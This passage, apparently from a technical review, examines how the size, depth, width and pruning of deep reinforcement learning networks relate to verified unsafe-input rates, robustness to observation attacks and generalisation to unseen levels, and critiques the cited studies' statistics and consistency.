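Suppose a robot has an obstacle on its right and a single input x between 0 and 1. Its network gives moving right a score of 4x and moving left a score of 2.2 + x. The robot hits the obstacle whenever 4x is greater than 2.2 + x, which means whenever x is above 0.733, so the true rate is 26.7%. Interval propagation approaches this figure by repeated halving:

| Range of x | Score for right | Score for left | Result |
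|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 2.2 to 3.2 | Undecided, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 2.2 to 2.7 | Safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 4 | 2.7 to 3.2 | Undecided, split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 to 3 | 2.7 to 2.95 | Undecided, split |
| 0.75 to 1 | 3 to 4 | 2.95 to 3.2 | Undecided, split |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 2 to 2.5 | 2.7 to 2.825 | Safe |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 2.5 to 3 | 2.825 to 2.95 | Undecided |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 3 to 3.5 | 2.95 to 3.075 | Undecided |
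| 0.875 to 1 | 3.5 to 4 | 3.075 to 3.2 | Unsafe |

The rate must now lie between 12.5% and 37.5%. One more round of halving narrows this to between 18.75% and 31.25%. The robot moves right for every x between 0.75 and 0.875, but the ranges overlap there because the method ignores that both scores depend on the same x. This error shrinks as the pieces get smaller. ProVe stops splitting at a preset precision because a piece that contains the exact boundary would otherwise never be settled.

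### Two tasks and four network sizes

Jumping World is a grid on which the agent must reach a target without moving into obstacles, whose positions change every episode. The agent has eight inputs: its two coordinates (with random noise of up to 0.5 on each), four on-off obstacle sensors and the target's two coordinates. It has four actions, one for each direction. The safety rule forbids moving towards a detected obstacle. Because moves are deterministic, an agent with an Adversarial Rate of 0% could never collide with an obstacle.

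In the second task, a wheeled robot must find a target without a map. Its inputs are 15 distance readings from a laser scanner and two values that locate the target, and its two outputs set its forward and turning speeds. The rules in this task cover only some of the ways to collide, so even a rate of 0% would not prove the robot safe.

Corsi and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and discarded those with success rates below about 95%. They then averaged the Adversarial Rates of the four best models of each size. Without the success threshold, an agent that has learned nothing could look safe. In the 2021 tests of ProVe, agents had few unsafe inputs early in training because they tended to stay still or circle the same point. Networks with two layers of 32 units passed the threshold in both tasks, so all four sizes had enough capacity. The results therefore apply to networks that are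 larger than necessary, not to networks that are too small.

The table gives the average rates in per cent, with their spreads. The weight counts are for Jumping World.

| Hidden layers × width | Weights | Jumping World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 1,408 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.69 ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 50,688 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 2.14 ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 199,680 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 2.52 ± 1.58 |
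| 6 × 256 | 330,752 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 4.59 ± 0.73 |

In both tasks, the average rises with each increase in network size. If size made no difference, the four averages would fall in this order by chance one time in 24 for one task, and one time in 576 for both. Corsi and colleagues conclude that small networks may be preferable for safety-critical tasks.

The text describes networks with 32 to 528 hidden neurons in total, but the table's labels include two layers of 32, which total 64, and six layers of 256, which total 1,536. Either the stated range or the labels must be wrong, so the network sizes are uncertain. If the labels are wrong, the following comparison of width and depth is also invalid.

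### Separating width from depth

The first step, from 2 × 32 to 4 × 128, changes both dimensions. The second doubles the width and keeps four layers, and the third adds two layers and keeps the width at 256. Corsi and colleagues don't compare these steps, but their averages and spreads allow a rough calculation. If the spreads are standard deviations across the four models, the changes and their approximate 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, are:

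| Comparison | What changes | Jumping World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 128 to 4 × 256 | Width | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | +0.38 (−2.0 to 2.8) |
| 4 × 256 to 6 × 256 | Depth | +0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08) | +2.07 (−0.3 to 4.4) |
| 2 × 32 to 6 × 256 | Both | +0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | +2.90 (0.9 to 4.9) |

The wider and deeper networks both have higher rates in both tasks. Width makes the larger difference in Jumping World, and depth makes the larger difference in navigation. Of the four intervals for changing width or depth alone, only one excludes zero, and only barely. The evidence for a difference between the smallest and largest networks is stronger. The intervals understate the uncertainty, because the four best models of a size aren't a random sample of what training produces.

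The navigation result is tentative evidence that depth matters beyond the number of weights. Adding two layers raised the rate by 82% with about two thirds more weights, while doubling the width raised it by 18% with nearly four times as many. This would fit the product-of-norms bound, which can grow quickly with depth, but there were only four models per size.

Rates also vary a great deal between training runs with the same network size. When Corsi and colleagues trained navigation agents with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from replayed experience, four random seeds gave rates of 1.0, 2.1, 4.5 and 6.5. This 5.5-point range is almost twice the difference in rates between the smallest and largest PPO networks.

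The comparison of activation functions also suggests that the results are noisy. Its ReLU agents averaged 0.05 in Jumping World, while the two-layer ReLU agents in the comparison of sizes averaged 0.09. If both batches used the task's basic network of two layers of 32 units, this gap is as large as the effect of a whole step in width or depth.

The choice of activation function had no consistent effect. In Jumping World, average rates ranged from 0.02 for agents with swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, to 0.11 for agents with tanh. In navigation, agents with tanh had the lowest average rate (1.05) and agents with swish had the highest (2.84). No agent with sigmoid activations reached the success threshold.

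### What happens near the unsafe inputs

Even an unsafe-input rate of 0.09% can lead to collisions that ordinary testing misses. Corsi and colleagues tested 25 Jumping World agents, five snapshots from each of five training runs, for 500 episodes each, and none collided in roughly 120,000 actions. ProVe found unsafe inputs for every seed, at rates between 0.05% and 0.09%, and sampling close to those inputs produced collision rates of 1.1% to 2.1%. The increase was much greater in navigation, where the robots collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary tests and 17% to 23% of tests near the unsafe inputs.

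The unsafe inputs were specific to each agent. When the researchers started four other navigation agents near the inputs that had been unsafe for the first agent, the collision rates were only 1% to 3%. In the 2017 Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, perturbations computed on one network often harmed others. But Huang and colleagues perturbed frames that an agent would meet in play, while the verifier can find small regions of unsafe inputs anywhere in the input domain. Knowing where one agent's regions are may tell an attacker little about another's.

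Unsafe regions also move during training. Corsi and colleagues mapped the share of unsafe inputs in each cell of the Jumping World grid at several points near the end of one run. Over 60 training updates, the share rose from 0.003 to 0.033 in one cell and fell from 0.069 to 0.029 in another. The agents performed about equally well throughout. Retraining an agent on the unsafe inputs found so far may therefore only shift the problem elsewhere. The movement also complicates comparing model sizes, since a model's share of unsafe inputs depends partly on when training stopped.

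### Unsafe volume is not return under attack

Some evidence links a larger share of unsafe inputs to more failures. In the 2021 ProVe paper, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli compared six controllers for avoiding collisions between aircraft, all of which achieved the maximum reward. Across these controllers, as the unsafe share fell from about 50% to about 5%, the estimated collision rate in a set of dangerous situations fell from 14.2% to 0.7%.

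They call the share of unsafe inputs an upper bound on the probability of failure in use. That holds if the agent rarely visits those inputs, as in their example of balancing a pole on a cart, but it isn't guaranteed, because an agent could spend most of its time in a tiny unsafe region.

The opposite error arises when the domain includes inputs the agent can never meet. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for agents whose networks carry a memory, a set of numbers called the hidden state, from one step to the next. In a 4 × 4 navigation grid, sampling from all conceivable hidden states gave a violation rate of 23.87%. Restricting the sample to states the agent could reach gave 1.42%, close to the exact figure of 1.44%, so most of the apparent violations came from unreachable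 states.

Even with a well-chosen domain, the Adversarial Rate doesn't determine what an observation attack can do. An attacker who can move the input by up to ε can use an unsafe input only if it lies within ε of a state that the agent visits. Suppose there is a single input between 0 and 1, 1% of the range is unsafe, and ε = 0.01. If the unsafe part is one block in the middle, the attacker can reach it from 3% of the range. If it is split into 100 evenly spaced slivers, the attacker can reach one from anywhere in the range.

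Corsi and colleagues report that the unsafe inputs of larger networks were more concentrated. A large network could therefore have more unsafe volume than a small one but fewer ordinary states that a small perturbation would make unsafe. The study doesn't measure return under attack, so it doesn't show whether this happens. The rate of unsafe inputs also doesn't distinguish a harmless detour from a mistake that ends the episode, unless the chosen safety rules do.

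### Why exact counting is limited to small networks

Deciding whether a ReLU network has even one unsafe input is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, and the network is a linear function only while the pattern of active units stays fixed. Two layers of 32 units have 2⁶⁴ conceivable patterns, or about 18 billion billion, and six layers of 256 have 2¹⁵³⁶. Verifiers rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the number left can still grow very quickly.

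Splitting the input domain has a similar problem. Halving each of the navigation robot's 17 inputs once produces 131,072 pieces, and halving each of the 28,224 pixels in a stack of game frames would produce 2²⁸²²⁴. ProVe can handle more inputs by processing many pieces at once on a graphics processor, but the number of pieces still doubles with each input that is split.

Counting all the unsafe inputs is harder than finding one. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that the counting problem is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their exact counter took 196 to 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five or ten inputs and the same hidden layers, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Listing the safe regions is no easier, so Marzari, Corsi and colleagues accept probabilistic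 guarantees in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*.

For larger cases, the 2023 paper approximates the count with a method called CountingProVe. It samples some unsafe inputs, splits the domain so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s such splits, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, and multiplying that count by 2ˢ gives an estimate for the whole domain. The program reduces each estimate by a small safety factor, repeats this 350 times and keeps the lowest result, which is a correct lower limit with at least 99% probability. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the number of unsafe ones.

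Corsi and colleagues used CountingProVe for a first evaluation, then checked rates below 1% with ProVe or another full verifier. The average rates are all below 1% for Jumping World and above 1% for navigation. In the 2023 tests, CountingProVe's intervals were 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points wide, while the average navigation rates of the smallest and largest networks differ by only 2.9 points. The actual errors may be much smaller than these guaranteed limits, but measurement error could still explain some of the differences between network sizes in navigation.

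ProVe may have its own bias against deeper networks, because it over-approximates the unsafe region and interval ranges tend to loosen as they pass through more layers. If it counted pieces still undecided at the finest precision as unsafe, a deeper network would get a higher unsafe rate even if it were no less safe.

### Later tests of wider and deeper agents

Later verification work has not repeated the comparison across four sizes. In Marzari and Marchesini's experiments, the exact baseline still took much longer on larger agents. It needed 223 seconds with four memory units and 1,051 seconds with eight, and it exceeded a 45-minute limit with 12. The grid grew along with the network, so neither these times nor the violation rates isolate the effect of network size. Sampling gave an estimate in a few hundredths of a second or less in every case.

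The closest later test is in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, by Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026). Their method is more like an observation attack than the Adversarial Rate is. They give a verifier two copies of the same policy, one with an input x and the other with x plus a small perturbation, and ask whether any x in the operating range makes the two copies choose very different actions. For each question, the verifier returns a proof of safety, a counterexample or, after ten minutes, no result.

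One of the agents Zangooei and colleagues tested allocates radio capacity in a mobile network. They compared policies with two and three hidden layers of 32 units, so only depth changed, and allowed each input to move by 0.01. They counted a violation when the allocation changed by at least 8 units out of 15, or 16 out of 30 in a version with more actions. With 15 units to allocate, the deeper policy had substantially more violations and more verification queries without a result. With 30 units, both policies obeyed the rules in most cases. They conclude that "deeper networks are not necessarily safer". However, they compared individual policies, so differences between training runs could explain the contrast.

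A policy that is safe on most inputs can still fail severely on others. In the two-layer policy with 30 units, a perturbation of only 0.001 changed the allocation from 3 units to 29. The network had few active devices at the time, a situation that was probably rare in training.

For width, they compared two versions of a video-streaming agent, with 64 and 128 units in each hidden layer. Both earned almost the same reward during training, although the wider one had 103,174 parameters and the narrower one 27,142. In tests of whether the agent ever lowers the video quality when the connection gets faster, the narrower version left about 45% fewer questions without a result. It was therefore easier to verify but not necessarily more robust, because the policy could be either safe or unsafe where a question went unanswered.

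## Experiments that remove weights from a policy

Corsi and colleagues trained a separate network for each size. Researchers can also study size by pruning a network, which means removing some of its weights by setting them to zero. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are absent. Pruning individual weights lowers the parameter count but usually leaves width and depth unchanged. It is also one of the few changes in size that researchers have tested together with disturbed observations in reinforcement learning.

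### Sparse agents under random noise

Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022), in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared sparse agents with dense (fully connected) ones. They trained DQN agents on three simple control tasks and 15 Atari games, and PPO and soft actor-critic agents on five simulated robots. They ran each setting at least ten times, with sparsities from 50% to 99%. One method started with a dense network and gradually removed its smallest weights. The other three started with sparse networks. One kept a fixed random set of connections, while the other two, SET and RigL, regularly replaced their weakest connections. SET chose the new connections at random, and RigL chose those with the largest gradients.

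They also trained small dense networks, narrowing the layers until the parameter count roughly matched that of the sparse networks. The depth stayed the same, so the dense networks differ from one another only in width.

Sparse networks almost always achieved a higher return than dense ones with the same number of parameters. Many agents could lose 80% to 90% of their weights with little drop in return. With soft actor-critic, cutting the actor's share of the parameters from about a third to a tenth rarely lowered the return, but giving the critic only 10% to 20% of them lowered it a lot. Much of a standard actor therefore seems unnecessary for a good return when there is no attack, and the actor is the network that an attacker has to attack after training.

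In a smaller test, Graesser and colleagues added noise to the screens that trained DQN agents saw in Pong, Qbert and MsPacman. The noise was independent for each pixel and had a standard deviation between 0 and 30, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The agents had 100%, 50% or 10% of the usual number of parameters, and the researchers tried to choose policies that played about equally well without noise.

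Under heavy noise, smaller networks generally did better than larger ones, and sparse networks did better than dense ones on average. Under light noise, the differences were small in most cases. With 10% of the parameters, RigL agents tolerated heavy noise better than dense agents in all three games. With 50%, the dense agent was the most robust in Qbert, but sparse agents did better in Pong and MsPacman. Graesser and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

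The noise was random, so the test doesn't show how these agents would respond to an attacker. A standard deviation of 30 is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 100 times the size of the chosen perturbations with which Huang and colleagues halved many agents' scores. The light-noise test showed little effect of network size. Its result is more relevant because the effects of small random and small chosen perturbations both depend on the network's gradient, but the light noise may have been too weak to change any network's actions.

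The noise also began only after training. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports an earlier finding that observation noise does far more harm during training than afterwards. A small network that copes well with noise after training might still learn poorly from noisy observations.

### Why pruning can only lower the bound

In October 2025, Pedley and colleagues attacked pruned agents with chosen perturbations and proved a theorem about pruning. Their surrogate for the Lipschitz constant, L̃, multiplies one number per layer. That number is the smaller of the Frobenius norm and √(C × R), where C is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column of the layer's matrix and R is the largest in any row. Setting a weight to zero only removes a term from the sums used to calculate these quantities, so L̃ can't rise. The SA-MDP value bound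 is proportional to L̃, so pruning a fixed network can't raise the guaranteed limit on the return that an attacker can take away.

Setting a weight to zero can raise a matrix's spectral norm, which is a good reason to replace that norm here. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41 and a Frobenius norm of 2. Setting the −1 to zero raises the spectral norm to 1.62 but lowers the Frobenius norm to 1.73.

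The theorem applies to a fixed set of weights. Further training can raise L̃ again, so Pedley and colleagues expect robustness to improve unevenly as sparsity increases.

The bound is also too loose to explain the size of any improvement in the agents. They draw each action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a small shift in the network's output changes the action probabilities a lot. With a discount of 0.99 and the ε of 0.075 used for Hopper, the theorem rules out any conceivable losses only if L̃ is below about 0.03. A policy with so low an L̃ could change its average action by at most 0.03 when the observation moved by one unit, which is probably too little to keep a hopping robot upright.

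### The trade-off between clean return and sensitivity

Removing every weight minimizes the bound on sensitivity, because the network then ignores its input. An attacker can't change such a policy's actions, but the policy is useless. Pedley and colleagues deal with this by splitting up the regret, which is how far a policy's return falls short of a reference policy's.

Suppose the reference policy earns 3,000. The unpruned agent earns 2,900 without an attack, and the pruned agent earns 2,800 without an attack and 2,000 under one. The pruned agent's regret under attack is 1,000. Of this, 100 was already there before pruning, 100 comes from the clean return that pruning cost, and 800 is the remaining gap between clean and attacked return. The theorem puts limits on the last two parts:

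regret under attack ≤ clean regret of the unpruned policy + αcK‖Δθ‖ + αcL̃′ε

The factors α and c come from the bounds on lost value described earlier. ‖Δθ‖ is the Euclidean norm of the removed weights, K measures how strongly the output responds to weight changes along the path from the original network to the pruned one, and L̃′ is the pruned network's surrogate. More pruning tends to raise the second term and lower the third, so an intermediate sparsity may be best.

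If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the half with the smallest magnitudes contribute only about 7% of the sum of squares, while a random half contribute about 50%. Removing the smallest weights should therefore reduce clean return less than removing random ones, but it also lowers the bound on sensitivity less.

*Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (Shamrai, 2025) derives a related limit on how far pruning one layer can move a controller's action. The limit is proportional to the spectral norm of the removed weights times a factor that includes the norms of all the other layers. A deep network whose layers have norms above 1 therefore gets a weaker guarantee against pruning, as it does against attacks. The bound covers a single action, not the return over an episode.

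### Attacks on pruned PPO agents

Pedley and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with five training runs per setting. After the first quarter of training, they gradually removed weights from both the actor and the critic. They compared four pruning methods:

- Random pruning removes weights without regard to their size.
- Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.
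- Magnitude pruning with a straight-through estimator also removes the smallest weights, but lets gradients pass through the removed ones during training.
- Saliency pruning uses gradients to estimate which weights matter least.

They then attacked the agents at every step with random noise, the value-guided attack (which lowers the value estimate of the agent's critic), the maximal action difference attack and Robust Sarsa. For each task, they used the same ε as Zhang and colleagues, between 0.05 and 0.15. The main baseline was an unpruned agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in action.

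For each method, the best sparsity was the one with the highest average of clean and robust return, both measured relative to the baseline. The reported best sparsities were about 30% to 50% in Hopper and Walker2d and 50% to 70% in HalfCheetah, with robust performance 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned agent. In HalfCheetah, agents kept their clean return up to about 70% sparsity. In Walker2d, robustness rose at first and then collapsed past 50% sparsity. Pruning also helped agents trained without the robustness penalty.

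The detailed results are less tidy. This table gives the average return under attack, relative to the baseline, at each method's best sparsity:

| Task | Magnitude | Magnitude, straight-through | Random | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.26 at 30% | 1.22 at 90% | 1.33 at 90% | 1.28 at 85% |
| Walker2d | 1.24 at 70% | 0.90 at 70% | 1.37 at 30% | 1.13 at 30% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.23 at 90% | 1.28 at 50% | 1.35 at 85% | 1.26 at 85% |

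Many of these sparsities fall outside the stated ranges. For magnitude pruning, which Pedley and colleagues consider the most stable method, the best sparsity is 70% in Walker2d and 90% in HalfCheetah. The 70% figure is also hard to reconcile with a collapse past 50%.

Random pruning has the highest score in all three tasks, although Pedley and colleagues describe it as the least reliable method. The theory could explain this, since random pruning removes more of the large weights and so lowers the bound further. The high scores could also be due to chance, because Pedley and colleagues chose the best sparsity using the same results that they report, and a method with more variable scores tends to have a higher maximum. If pruning had no effect, and the scores at seven sparsities varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would still average about 1.14.

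The gains also varied between training runs. Pedley and colleagues report the return of the worst run for each of the 12 combinations of task and method. In seven combinations, that return was below the unpruned baseline, and in one on Walker2d it was 0.22 times the baseline. If the baseline is an average run, the worst run would normally fall somewhat below it, but these figures don't support their statement that the gains persist across runs.

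Pruning helped most against the action-difference attack and Robust Sarsa. In Hopper, it raised the return under these attacks by several hundred points at sparsities of 40% to 60%. Gains against the value-guided attack were smaller and less consistent. Pedley and colleagues suggest that pruning lowers a policy's overall sensitivity but leaves weaknesses at particular inputs. Another possible reason is that the value-guided attack relies on the agent's critic, which pruning also changes, so the quality of the attack may change with sparsity.

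None of the reported attacks used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which was the strongest kind in all four of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. Three of the four attacks follow gradients, so a pruned policy could appear more robust than it is if pruning only makes its gradients less useful. Tests of pruned image classifiers have the same problem. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adversarial Pruning* that tests with a single attack are often unreliable, and they re-tested published pruning methods with stronger attacks under uniform conditions. A similar test of pruned agents would need to include trained attackers.

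### Underfitting at high sparsity

A heavily pruned agent that does badly even without an attack is underfitting, either because it has too few weights left or because training failed.

Training, rather than a shortage of weights, seems to have been the problem in Walker2d. With 17 inputs, 6 outputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, the actor has 71,424 weights, so 35,712 remain at 50% sparsity. The standard PPO actor that Graesser and colleagues used for the same task had two layers of 64 units, or 5,568 weights. Half of the larger network is probably enough to represent a walking policy, although a policy that must also resist attacks may need more. More likely, the agent lost connections it relied on and could not recover in time.

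The timing of the removals supports this reading. Pedley and colleagues got smoother results by updating the set of removed weights every 10 to 20 steps than by updating it at every step. Their bound implies that small, frequent removals are better, but the network seems to need time to adjust between them.

A policy can deteriorate gradually when the network is retrained between rounds of pruning. In 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* described an early example, a network pruned by 2% at a time and retrained after each step. Its policy changed little at 40% sparsity. At 60% its error rate had doubled, and at 80% the policy was drastically different.

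Extreme sparsity can also worsen the data an agent learns from. *RNM-TD3* (2026) describes this problem in Humanoid, a simulated walking task, where its networks keep as few as one weight in eight from the start. Removing the wrong weights can cut the path from a knee sensor to a leg motor. The agent then tries to balance by moving its arms and soon falls over, so it collects only short episodes that teach it little about walking. To avoid such failures, *Eau De Q-Network* (Vincent, Faust and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's learning progress to determine how far to prune.

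The damage from pruning depends on more than the fraction of weights removed. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) used a program that calculates exactly how likely a policy is to break a safety rule. In an obstacle-avoidance task, removing all the connections from a single input, x, lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a stock-trading task, removing the input for the selling price had no effect on the probability of avoiding bankruptcy.

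Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *PruneCheck*, found an even larger contrast in robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The part of each network that chose the movements had 24 connections to the part that processed the images, and the researchers kept only one. On one set of tasks, keeping the deepest connection changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, whereas keeping the connection that a published importance score ranked highest reduced it from 100% to 0%. Neither this study nor that of Gross and Spieker involved an attacker, but both show why a plot of robustness against sparsity may reflect the pruning method more than the network's size.

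### Whether pruning can hurt robustness

Pruning cannot raise the bound in Pedley and colleagues' *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, but it can raise a network's actual sensitivity. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden ReLU units, each with an input weight of 1, and output weights of 1 and −1. The two units cancel, so the output is zero for every x and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Each layer has a Frobenius norm of √2, so the surrogate, which is the product of these norms, is √2 × √2 = 2.

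Pruning the output weight of −1 reduces the second layer's norm to 1, so the surrogate falls from 2 to 1.41 and the guarantee improves. But the output now equals x whenever x is positive, so the true Lipschitz constant rises from 0 to 1 and the network becomes more sensitive.

Magnitude pruning can have the same problem. If the output weights are 1 and −0.99, the network is almost insensitive, with a true Lipschitz constant of 0.01. Magnitude pruning first removes the −0.99, the smallest weight in magnitude, and this raises the constant to 1. Trained policies are unlikely to contain many pairs that cancel so closely, and further training could repair the damage. Still, partial cancellation may help a policy ignore an irrelevant input, and pruning could undo it. Pedley and colleagues note that pruning does not necessarily lower their tighter, local bound.

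ul Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, pruned trained PPO agents on the same three robot tasks without retraining them. The networks had hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Removing all weights smaller than a threshold lowered the return at every threshold, both with and without an attack by the fast gradient sign method. Removing the largest weights instead sometimes raised the return, especially in Hopper and Walker2d.

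These results show that pruning can reduce the return under attack. They don't contradict the theorem, which limits only the gap between clean and attacked return. They are also weak evidence about moderate pruning, because ul Abdeen and Jin spaced their thresholds evenly between the smallest and largest weights. Most weights were small, so even low thresholds removed most of the network.

Removing large weights may have helped because large weights make a policy sensitive, but the clean return also rose, so pruning may have improved a mediocre policy in general. The Walker2d agents earned only about 2,000 before pruning, compared with 4,472 for the undefended agent in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 test. The attack results are also hard to interpret because iterated attacks did less damage than a single gradient step, when a well-tuned iterated attack should usually do at least as much.

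Studies of image classifiers don't settle the question either. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2023) found that pruning generally improved the robustness that a verifier could guarantee. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that pruning classifiers that had not been adversarially trained made little difference to their robustness. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska and Grolig, 2023), a review of the field, noted that some experiments had contradictory results.

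### Pruned large networks and small dense ones

A pruned large network and a small dense one can have the same number of weights but very different shapes. Removing 90% of the weights from the Walker2d actor leaves about 7,140. The network still has two layers of 256 units, but each unit in the second layer has about 26 connections from the first on average. A dense network with nearly the same number of weights would have two layers of 74 units. Even if the pruned network were more robust than the original, that result would not show that a narrower network is more robust than a wider one.

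How a network becomes small also matters. In Graesser and colleagues' experiments, networks with a fixed random set of connections did much worse than networks pruned during training to the same sparsity. Pruning can select which connections to keep based on what the large network has learned, which isn't possible when a network starts small.

An experiment with image classifiers shows how large this advantage can be when the final networks have the same shape. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed whole filters, which are groups of weights that detect a pattern in an image. This pruning made the network narrower but left it dense. They first trained a small network from scratch to recognise handwritten digits under attack. Its accuracy was 11.35% with and without an attack, which is exactly the share of ones in the standard MNIST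 test set, so the network had probably learned to answer "one" for every image.

A network that started four times as wide and was pruned to the same small size during adversarial training reached 96.22% accuracy on ordinary images and 89.41% under attack. The small network therefore had enough capacity to represent a robust classifier, but training it directly did not produce one. If agents behave similarly, a small dense agent that fails under attack may be underfitting because of how it was trained, and pruning a larger agent could produce a robust policy of the same size.

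None of the agent experiments compared sparse networks with narrower dense ones under adversarial attack. Pedley and colleagues attacked pruned agents but did not train narrower dense ones. Graesser and colleagues trained both sparse and narrower dense agents but disturbed them only with random noise. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that sparsity allows very large agents to benefit from further growth, so it can also help training for reasons unrelated to a small parameter count. None of the studies that disturbed the observations of sparse or pruned agents compared networks with different numbers of layers, so they provide no evidence about depth.

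## Network size and performance in unseen environments

Most pruning experiments test an agent on the task it trained on. Other researchers train networks of different sizes and then test the agents on levels that weren't in their training. These tests show whether larger agents rely more on accidental features of their training levels, which an attacker could also exploit. They don't measure robust return.

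### How an agent memorises its training levels

Testing an agent in its training environment hides this kind of overfitting. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, split the random seeds that set the start of each episode into training seeds and test seeds. The generalisation gap is the average return on the training seeds minus that on the test seeds.

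The number of seeds needed to close the gap depends on the task. A simulated arm throwing a ball into a box needed only five training seeds to handle new box positions. When the researchers added four more boxes and indicated which one was the target, a gap remained even with 100 seeds.

The researchers also tested memorisation directly on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They divided the states into bins and multiplied the reward in some bins by random numbers between −1 and 1. With one training seed, the agent learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, the same network lacked the capacity to memorise them all, so it learned the true reward instead, unless they randomised every bin.

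### Network comparisons on CoinRun and Procgen

CoinRun is a video game made to measure overfitting to levels. A program generates each level from a seed. The agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited number, each for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times and tested every agent on new levels.

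They compared two convolutional networks, which process images by applying small filters across them. Nature-CNN is the three-layer network from early work on Atari games. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that information can bypass the block. These are the percentages of levels that the agents solved:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
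|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues write that IMPALA-CNN did better than Nature-CNN on new levels for every training set, but the two did equally well when trained on 100 levels. Both solved almost all of those training levels but only two thirds of the new ones, so the better network did not make up for having so few levels.

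With 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN solved about 10 percentage points more of the new levels than Nature-CNN but only 1.3 points more of the training levels, so its advantage came mostly from overfitting less. With 16,000 training levels, it was again about 10 points ahead on new levels but also 8.8 points ahead on training levels, which suggests that Nature-CNN was mostly underfitting. Nature-CNN either lacked the capacity for so many levels or learned too slowly to master them in 256 million steps.

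IMPALA-CNN is deeper than Nature-CNN but has only slightly more parameters. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the counts as 622,000 and 600,000. Comparing the two networks therefore shows the combined effect of depth and residual connections, but little about the effect of parameter count. Cobbe and colleagues also tested IMPALA-Large, which has five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels (the convolutional equivalent of units) in each layer. It performed better still, though both depth and width had increased. Even larger networks brought diminishing returns.

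Factors other than network size also affected the gap. For agents trained on 500 levels, a penalty on large weights, dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalisation and random masking of the images each improved performance on new levels. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these.

Procgen extends the same design to 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. To test the effect of network size, the researchers kept the depth of IMPALA-CNN the same and multiplied its number of channels by 1, 2 and 4. Four times the channels means about 16 times the parameters. They trained each network on 500 levels, with three runs per setting,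 and lowered the learning rate for the wider networks.

The wider networks did better on new levels fairly consistently, though the gain was much larger in some games than in others. This is the clearest evidence in the section that width alone can help an agent in new environments. Wider networks also learned faster when the supply of levels was unlimited and the agent couldn't overfit to a fixed set, so part of their advantage is better learning. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

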